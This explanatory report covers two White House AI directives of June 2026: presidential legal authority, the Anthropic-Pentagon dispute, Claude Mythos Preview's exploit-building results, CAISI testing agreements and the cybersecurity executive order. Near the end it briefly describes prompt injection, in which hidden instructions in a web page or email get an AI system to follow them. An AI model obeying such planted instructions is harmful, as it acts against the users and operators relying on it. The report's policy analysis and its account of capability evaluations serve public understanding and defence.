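# The two White House directives on artificial intelligence of June 2026

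## What presidential directives do, and US policy on AI up to January 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gives federal agencies 30 to 60 days to strengthen their computer defences and to design a voluntary arrangement that lets the government see the artificial intelligence (AI) models most capable of hacking before their release. On 5 June he signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It directs the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War) and the intelligence agencies to adopt commercial AI faster and to make sure that no supplier can switch it off.

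Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, an article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, argues that the Pentagon lacks the money to carry out the directives. Lackey writes that the White House issued both "in the span of two weeks", but the same paragraph gives dates three days apart.

### The legal force of an order and a memorandum

An executive order is a written instruction from a president to the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them, but presidents have done so since 1789, when George Washington asked the heads of departments for an account of their affairs. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, an order has the force of law if the president is using a power that the Constitution gives the office or that Congress has delegated.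 Otherwise, it has no legal effect.

The Supreme Court enforced the condition in 1952. Harry Truman had ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a strike during the Korean War, and the steel companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Court struck the order down because neither statute nor the Constitution authorised it and lawmaking belongs to Congress. Later courts have relied most on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that a president's power is greatest with authorisation from Congress, uncertain where Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" against Congress's will. Trump signed both June directives under the general authority of "the Constitution and the laws", without naming a particular statute. That is probably enough for most of their contents, since a president hardly needs a specific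 statute to tell the defence secretary to revise a policy.

A national security presidential memorandum does much the same thing as an executive order. This type of directive developed after the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019), and almost every administration renames it. George W. Bush signed National Security Presidential Directives, Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directives, and Joe Biden signed National Security Memoranda. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2000, as Richards recounts, that a directive's legal effect depends on its substance, not its title. The practical difference is that executive orders generally have to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, whereas presidents classify many national security directives, some for decades. Trump published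 NSPM-11 but also ordered a classified annex to it, so the public text is incomplete.

Both forms bind officials and agencies. They affect companies indirectly, sometimes through powers over private business that Congress has given the president. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets a president require firms to put national defence contracts ahead of other work, and Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat plants operating during the pandemic. A president can also set conditions for companies that want federal contracts. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice that their workers need not join a union. Courts also review such conditions, and in 1996 a federal appeals court struck down an order that barred contracts with employers who permanently replaced strikers.

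Bush's union notice also shows how easily one president can undo another's work. Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in February 1993, George W. Bush restored it in February 2001, and Obama revoked it again in January 2009. An order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, but a successor can cancel it without anyone's approval, unless Congress has written its terms into a statute. Congress can also cancel an order that rests on power it delegated, but it seldom does, because the president can veto the cancellation. One study that Richards cites found that Congress had modified fewer than 4 percent of executive orders.

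Congress can more easily withhold money. The Constitution reserves spending decisions to Congress, so a president can order an agency to build a computing centre but cannot supply the funds for it. Agencies are therefore to carry out both of Trump's directives "subject to the availability of appropriations". Between 1997 and 2009, Congress repeatedly used appropriations acts to bar spending on a legal office that Franklin Roosevelt had provided for by executive order in 1943. Congress can refuse to fund even a directive that it cannot repeal because it rests on powers that belong to the president alone.

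A president cannot create a federal crime either, since that takes a statute. In the White House order of 2 June, Trump instead told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. The order does not change the offences or their penalties. Each directive also ends with a standard clause that gives outsiders, such as companies and citizens, no right to enforce it in court. An agency that misses a deadline answers to the White House.

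### The agencies

A few government bodies carry out most of the tasks in the two directives. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and can issue directives that civilian agencies must follow. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency group, sets security policy for computer systems that carry classified information or support military and intelligence operations. The Director of National Intelligence oversees the 18 organisations of the intelligence community.

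The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, prepares the budget, controls the release of money Congress has appropriated, and coordinates the drafting of executive orders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and has no power to regulate AI companies. NIST houses the government's AI testing centre. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

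### Biden's order and memorandum, 2023 and 2024

Biden's main measure on AI was Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most of it assigned tasks to agencies, but one part applied directly to developers. Biden used the Defense Production Act to require companies building the largest models to report their training plans, their protections against theft of the finished models, and their safety test results to the Commerce Department. Until the department wrote its own definition, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well. Developers did not need permission to train or release a model.

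The order also called for a separate memorandum on national security, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024 as National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Much of it concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Biden made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact for developers willing to submit such models for testing, before or after release. If companies cooperated, the institute was to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, before their release. The tests were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the development of other models with these capabilities.

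The institute handled unclassified testing, while classified testing went to agencies that already held the relevant secrets. The NSA had 120 days to develop a quick, systematic way to test how much a misused model could accelerate offensive hacking, and the Energy Department was to examine models' knowledge of nuclear and radiological weapons. Agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days. Participation was voluntary for developers. If the institute found a model dangerous, it could tell the company and recommend precautions, but it had no power under NSM-25 to block a release.

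In NSM-25, Biden told agencies to adopt AI quickly as well as safely. He warned that the country risked losing ground to competitors if they moved too slowly, and told them to simplify purchasing, speed up the approval of AI for classified systems, and use every legal means of bringing foreign AI experts to the United States. In NSPM-11, Trump blamed "previous administrations" for bureaucracy that slowed the military's use of AI, and Biden had in fact added a good deal of procedure.

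The limits on military and intelligence uses came in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Under it, agencies could not use AI to:

- track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights;
- infer a person's emotional state, except for a lawful and justified reason such as the health of consenting staff;
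- give the final ruling on an asylum claim;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
- remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Some of the framework's other bans added little because they covered only conduct that was already unlawful, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech. The rules on casualty estimates and nuclear weapons added more because they applied even to conduct that was otherwise lawful.

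The framework allowed certain other uses, which it classed as "high-impact", only with precautions. These uses included identifying a person in real time by biometrics alone for military action, and labelling someone a suspected terrorist. Before using AI in these ways, an agency had to write down the expected benefits and risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators, and make particular people accountable for the decisions. It also had to list the use in a yearly inventory. However, an agency's chief AI officer could waive the precautions for up to a year, and then renew the waiver, on finding that they would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer could not waive the outright bans. For autonomous weapons, the framework deferred to the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09.

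### Trump's reversal and the Pentagon's strategy

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, including its reporting duty, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that several tasks in the June 2026 order resemble tasks in the rescinded one. Biden had written NSM-25 to carry out a section of the rescinded order, but it stayed formally in force for more than sixteen months after the rescission, until Trump replaced it with NSPM-11.

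On 23 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made American "dominance" in AI the stated goal of federal policy and gave White House advisers 180 days to produce a plan for it. The resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 had three parts, according to New Space Economy's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Promote Advanced AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026): faster innovation, more domestic infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. Trump issued executive orders alongside it to promote exports of American AI technology, speed up permits for data centres, and keep ideological bias out of the AI that federal agencies buy. The last of these again used the government's purchasing power to influence how companies build their products.

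The Pentagon followed on 9 January 2026 with three coordinated memoranda, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promoted in a speech three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In one memorandum, the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He wanted the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, arguing that the department could not work with models months or years old. He also made a supplier's ability to meet that schedule a primary criterion in future purchases.

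The strategy set up seven projects, funded from existing programmes and the large budget law of 2025. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technologists to try out new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for planning campaigns and for the steps that lead to a strike. GenAI.mil offers leading commercial models to the department's three million military and civilian staff, at every classification level. Each project has a single leader who reports progress monthly. The projects had six months to present something to a real user.

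Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk to the department than "imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend. Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement not set by statute. But a cabinet secretary cannot set aside a president's memorandum, so the bans and precautions of 2024 still formally applied to the Pentagon while its leadership was telling staff to treat obstacles as if the country were at war.

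AI companies' usage policies commonly forbid certain applications of their models, including some that the law allows. Hegseth also wrote in the strategy that the department must use models free of any such constraint on lawful military use. He gave the Pentagon's head of purchasing 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services.

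## February to May 2026: the events that led to the directives

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, refused the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms and would not let the military use the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early March Hegseth formally labelled the company a risk to national security. A month later Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, an analysis for the Arms Control Association, Klare (2026) connects the contract dispute to NSPM-11 and the new model to the executive order.

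### The two uses Anthropic refused

Until autumn 2025 the Pentagon seemed content with Anthropic's terms. The fullest account of the relationship is in *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude through the software contractor Palantir since November 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon nevertheless gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

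For a time, Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon allowed on its classified network, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026). During the war with Iran, the military combined Claude with Palantir's Maven system to sift intelligence and suggest targets.

The disagreement began over a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted permission for itself, its contractors and its subcontractors to use every version of Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to all but the two uses its policy already excluded.

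Anthropic's chief executive publicly explained the exceptions on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Amodei's objection on surveillance was partly to the law itself, which lets agencies buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. A promise to stay within the law would therefore not have prevented the surveillance Anthropic feared. The company also told the court that Claude might collect far more information than its operators intended and so break civil liberties laws by accident.

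Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved, "may prove critical" to national defence. He objected to using current models to control them because, he wrote, the models made too many errors. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make these systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not taken up the offer.

The Pentagon argued that it, rather than its suppliers, should control how the military uses AI. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and a principal negotiator, said in February that a company could not sell AI to the department and then stop the AI from doing the department's work. In a court declaration he described a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. Commanders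 would not want to depend on reaching a supplier by phone. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, though he did not identify anything the company had done to stop that use.

Hegseth told a Senate committee on 30 April that "humans make decisions" and that AI "is not making lethal decisions". If so, the Pentagon was not asking to immediately do what Anthropic refused to allow. It wanted the limits set by statutes and its own policies, which the government can change, while Anthropic wanted them in a contract, which the government could not change alone.

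### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude, or he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it can bar the supplier from contracts. According to Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. He rejected the demand and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

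At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump announced on his social network, Truth Social, that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon also announced a deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that day.

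The formal letters that reached Anthropic on 4 March were much narrower than these posts. The Pentagon relied on two statutes. One, passed in 2011, lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military and intelligence systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The Pentagon had never before applied the label to an American company. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The government's lawyer later agreed in court that Hegseth's wider ban had "absolutely no legal effect at all", and answered "I don't know" when the judge asked why Hegseth had announced it.

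Customers still reacted to the posts. The Treasury Department said it was ending its use of Claude. More than a hundred business customers wrote to Anthropic, worried about being associated with the company, and deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars stalled. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices and commands 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

In a memorandum supporting the designation, Michael argued that Anthropic could use its privileged access to secretly corrupt Claude, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He cited the company's terms, its statements to the press and its questions about military operations as signs of hostility. Anthropic replied that it could not reach, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once other contractors had installed it on classified systems cut off from the internet. Michael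 did not dispute this in his later declaration, and the government's lawyer knew of no evidence that Anthropic could change its products without the Pentagon's consent. Three weeks after making the finding, the Pentagon was still auditing its systems for such a risk.

### Two courts

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. On 26 March the California district court blocked Trump's ban on federal use, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the designation under the 2011 statute while the case continued. The judge found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. She also found that the Pentagon had probably broken the statute by not considering milder measures, and had given the company no chance to respond. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to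 stop buying Claude and choose a supplier with fewer conditions.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which on 8 April declined to suspend the designation under the second statute. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But they gave more weight to keeping courts from supervising how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts. Anthropic could therefore keep its contracts with other agencies but not win new ones from the Pentagon.

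Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes the full hearing on 19 May. Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice. Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the fear of a remote "kill switch" and asked Anthropic about the models the Pentagon would need three months later, which would be very different from the current ones. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of "new red lines" in future negotiations.

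This is a better argument than Michael's theory of sabotage. A company with no access to the Claude already on a military network still decides how to train the next version and on what terms to sell it. But as Anthropic's lawyer replied, this is a stronger reason to buy from someone else than to brand the company a security threat. The court had not ruled when Trump signed the directives, and it upheld the designation in September.

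### Eight other suppliers

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from other companies on its classified networks. Its first press release named seven: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, SpaceX, the chipmaker Nvidia, and Reflection, a start-up that Nvidia backs. The Pentagon added Oracle later that day, according to Breaking Defense (2026). All eight agreed to "lawful operational use". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the agreements cover the classified environments the Pentagon calls Impact Levels 6 and 7. Officials said the tools would help staff combine data and make decisions in combat.

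Michael said in a television interview that day that the dispute showed it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". That holds whatever one thinks of Anthropic's limits, because a military with only one approved model could lose the use of it if the supplier went bankrupt, had a technical failure or objected on principle. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Washington Examiner that access to the new systems was "long overdue".

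The agreements gave the Pentagon alternatives, but it still could not predict what a supplier might demand in the next negotiation. Trump addressed this in NSPM-11 by requiring certain contract terms.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day before the Washington court refused to suspend the designation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

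To carry out a cyberattack, an attacker needs both a flaw and an exploit, which is a working means of taking advantage of the flaw. Mythos improved most at producing exploits. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. Opus had found flaws in the Firefox browser, which Firefox's developers then repaired. The researchers asked each model to turn those flaws into working exploits against the unrepaired version. Opus succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits.

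They also ran the models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus reached the third level once, while Mythos reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully updated targets. Employees with no formal security training had asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by the next morning.

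Anthropic could publish details of very few flaws, because developers had repaired less than 1 percent of them. It hired security experts to check reports of the rest before sending them out. The experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 cases, and were within one level in 98 percent. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from this to more than a thousand critical flaws. That estimate is less certain than the agreement rate, because they sent the worst-looking reports to the experts first, so the 198 may not be typical. But later results suggest they had the scale about right. By 2 June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

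The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any such exercise before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no staff or software defending it, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and also found a major advance in developing exploits.

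Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use. The aim was to let defenders repair their systems before attackers obtained a similar model.

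### Why officials took it as a warning

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest banks to a meeting at short notice. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk from Mythos and similar models and were protecting themselves. The failure of any of these banks could threaten the wider financial system. Some of Bloomberg's sources thought Powell's presence showed that the concern was unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

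Officials had reason to worry about more than one company. Mythos's hacking skill came with general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, not from specific training by Carlini and colleagues, and every leading developer was pursuing the same improvements. OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5-Cyber, which added to the alarm in Washington, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Klare quotes Michael Sulmeyer, a former assistant defence secretary for cyber policy, who thought China might be closer to an equivalent than many American policymakers hoped.

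The government also had little say over who received such a model. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on 10 April that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". In its announcement, however, Anthropic said it did not plan a general release of Mythos Preview and would offer models of similar ability once it had developed better safeguards. Either way, the restriction depended on the company's consent, and another developer could have published an equally capable model without telling anyone in advance.

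Mythos also complicated the dispute with the Pentagon, because the administration was defending the designation in court while working out how to use Anthropic's new model against cyber threats. Amodei met senior officials at the White House on 17 April, and Trump said soon afterwards that a deal was "possible". Michael tried to separate the two issues by calling Mythos "a separate national security moment" that concerned the whole government.

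### CAISI's testing agreements

The government already had one way to access unreleased models, through agreements with their developers. CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reports. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

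CAISI can test these companies' models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with some or all safeguards removed. This helps testers measure what a model can do, because a model with safeguards might refuse the task. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

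Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing commercial AI. But the agreements were voluntary, and NIST's announcement did not mention a fixed period of government access before release or a threshold at which a model would need special handling. The White House was drafting an executive order that would add both, also on a voluntary basis.

### The order that Trump postponed

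Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, and the White House had invited leading AI executives to the Oval Office for the ceremony. He called off the signing hours beforehand. "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," he told reporters, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026). He also said he did not want a "blocker" to America's lead over China. Politico published the draft the next day, so outsiders could later compare it with the signed text.

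People inside and outside the government opposed the order. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in late March, called the president that Thursday to object, according to Fortune (2026). Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made similar calls. Both men run companies that develop advanced models, so the order would have affected their products. Officials at the National Economic Council and on Vice President JD Vance's staff who favoured faster AI development sided with them, Semafor reports. OpenAI supported the order, according to one of Semafor's sources.

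Trump may not have needed much persuading to delay the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes an unnamed source as saying that the main reason for the delay was that he "just hates regulation". The source also dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", using a mocking term for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the "doomers" remark to Sacks, but Axios does not.

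Some of the alarm arose because, before the draft was ready, a few officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new medicines before companies can sell them, but the draft gave the government no such power over AI models. Lennett found that both the draft and the signed order state that nothing in them authorises mandatory licensing or approval of models. Defense One lists this provision as part of the "new version", which could suggest that the objectors got it added.

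Trump signed the order in private twelve days later. In *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, Pompilio (2026) calls it "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences, both in the section on frontier models.

The larger change was to how long the government would have access to a model. The draft let developers give it access for up to 90 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, the organisations allowed to use it before the general public. The signed order cut this to 30 days, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The period affects defenders as well as developers' profits, because trusted partners include operators of critical infrastructure, who would use the model to find flaws in their own systems. If Anthropic had given the government the full 90 days with Mythos, starting on 7 April, its partners would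 have had to wait until July.

The second change gave Commerce Secretary Lutnick a formal place in the consultations on designing the test for which models the order covers. The draft included the director of NIST in those consultations, but the signed order names the secretary, acting through that director. The same NIST staff would probably do the work in either case.

Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and formerly Vance's counsel, called the shorter period a "minor win" for the technology industry. He thought Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war", because Trump had signed practically the same document. The government would still set the standard for a covered model and help choose who received it early, and companies still feared that a voluntary arrangement would become mandatory.

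## 2 June 2026: the executive order on AI and cybersecurity

Executive Order 14409 is five pages long. Section 2 deals with the defence of computer networks, Section 3 with frontier models, and Section 4 with criminals who use AI. Trump gave agencies 30 days for most of the defensive work and 60 days to prepare the arrangements for frontier models, so the deadlines fell on 2 July and 1 August. These are the tasks in the White House text:

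| Task | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July |
| Prioritise the defence of the Pentagon's systems | Defence secretary | 2 July |
| Issue binding directives and guidance on civilian federal systems, AI-enabled defensive tools, and access to such tools for local authorities and critical infrastructure | Homeland security secretary, through CISA | 2 July |
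| Form the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury secretary, consulting the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA | 2 July |
| Find out whether existing grant programmes can fund AI tools that detect software flaws | OMB director | 2 July |
| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |
| Develop a classified benchmarking process and a threshold for covered frontier models | Treasury secretary; defence secretary, through the NSA; homeland security secretary, through CISA | 1 August |
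| Design the voluntary framework | The same three secretaries, with AI developers | 1 August |
| Prioritise prosecutions of AI-enabled computer crime | Attorney general | None |

### Network defence

The two military tasks are the vaguest. The committee and the defence secretary had to take "appropriate and expeditious action", but the order names no document or result that would show they had done so. CISA's task is easier to check because it had to publish directives. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which Trump named as examples of critical infrastructure, were to get easier access to security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

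CISA had lost about a third of its staff since 2025, and the president's 2027 budget proposed cutting its funding by $707 million, as Chilukuri, Remler and colleagues (2026) point out in a line-by-line commentary for the Center for a New American Security, a think-tank. Vivek Chilukuri adds that many rural hospitals and local utilities have barely caught up with the security practices of ten years ago. A hospital with no security staff can do little with a list of newly found flaws. Similarly, Safa Shahwan Edwards says the order offers access but no money for training, in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026), a collection of comments from the Atlantic Council.

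The clearinghouse addresses the problem that AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them, which Mythos had made worse. If several companies point similar models at the same program, its developers may receive the same report many times, mixed with false ones. The clearinghouse was to divide up the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to repair first and coordinate the distribution of repairs. AI companies and infrastructure operators could choose whether to take part.

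Trump's choice of the Treasury to lead it surprised many specialists. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* (2026), Nicholas Leiserson writes that neither AI nor cybersecurity is a core competence of the department. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), attributes the choice to the importance of protecting banks and to Bessent's early contacts with the AI industry. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren suggests that the Treasury may be one of the few departments with capacity left after the cuts elsewhere. Bessent could probably persuade companies to take part, but he would need the NSA and CISA for the technical work.

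The government already had a central catalogue of software flaws, the National Vulnerability Database, with a historically large backlog. Sara Ann Brackett of the Atlantic Council notes that CISA and NIST had already duplicated each other's work, and expects a third body to add to the confusion. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and warns that sensitive data gathered in one place would attract attackers. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) advises companies that a court might later order the release of what they report, though a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may protect some of it.

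Even a well-run clearinghouse would leave most fixes to others. Ferren considers finding flaws "often the easy part" for defenders. School districts and water plants often fail to install available fixes, and buying stolen passwords is still cheaper for criminals than developing new exploits with AI.

The provisions on grants and hiring are modest. The order required OMB only to determine whether any existing programme had suitable money available, not to award any.

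### Prosecution under existing law

Section 4, on prosecutions under existing fraud and computer-crime laws, also covers people who use AI to commit further crimes after gaining access to a computer. It specifically covers the use of AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. The order leaves the offences unchanged and, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), creates no new civil liability.

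Prosecutors may find the older laws hard to apply to AI agents. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database, the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to see data on a computer does not break the main anti-hacking law by looking at it for an improper reason. An agent that uses a valid login to collect records for a purpose the owner never approved might therefore not break that law, though one that gets round a password still would. Ropes & Gray still advise companies to check what their agents can access.

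In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI system follows them. Mariami Tkeshelashvili of the Institute for Security and Technology doubts that existing law clearly covers this, because the attacker never enters the system directly. Prosecutors might still charge wire fraud if the attacker obtained money. If there is a gap in the statutes, Section 4 could not fill it.

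### What counts as a covered frontier model

A covered frontier model is one whose "advanced cyber capabilities" pass a threshold, which the order does not specify. Biden's 2023 reporting rule depended on the amount of computing used in training, which developers could calculate beforehand, whereas they can establish a model's hacking ability only by testing it. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes covered models as the most powerful, "high energy" ones, but neither energy use nor size is part of the order's definition.

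The Treasury, defence and homeland security secretaries had to "develop and maintain" a classified benchmarking process, meaning a set of tests for comparing models. They had to consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science and technology adviser and, through the director of NIST, the commerce secretary. "Maintain" presumably means updating the tests as models improved.

The order then gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and Pentagon officials. The wording is ambiguous. The only determination in the order's preceding sentence is where to set the threshold, yet Cooley and most other commentators think the director also decides whether a particular model crosses it. That reading is more practical, since the order names no one else to judge individual models. The commerce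 secretary is included in the consultations on designing the process but not in those on the determination.

Which models are covered also depends on whether the threshold moves. If the tests gave scores from 0 to 100, a fixed threshold of 60 would eventually cover ordinary models as the industry improved, while a rising one would cover only the leaders. James Sanders, in the Center for a New American Security's commentary, expects officials to face this choice with any threshold and notes that classification lets them make it out of public view.

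Sacks offered a third reading, writing that the order was meant for models that represent "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not for small updates, according to Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* (2026). On that reading, the model at 64 would escape review because it improved so little on its predecessor. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks got agreement to limit the order to advanced models. But the signed text does not require a step change, so the NSA's director could adopt Sacks's reading or ignore it.

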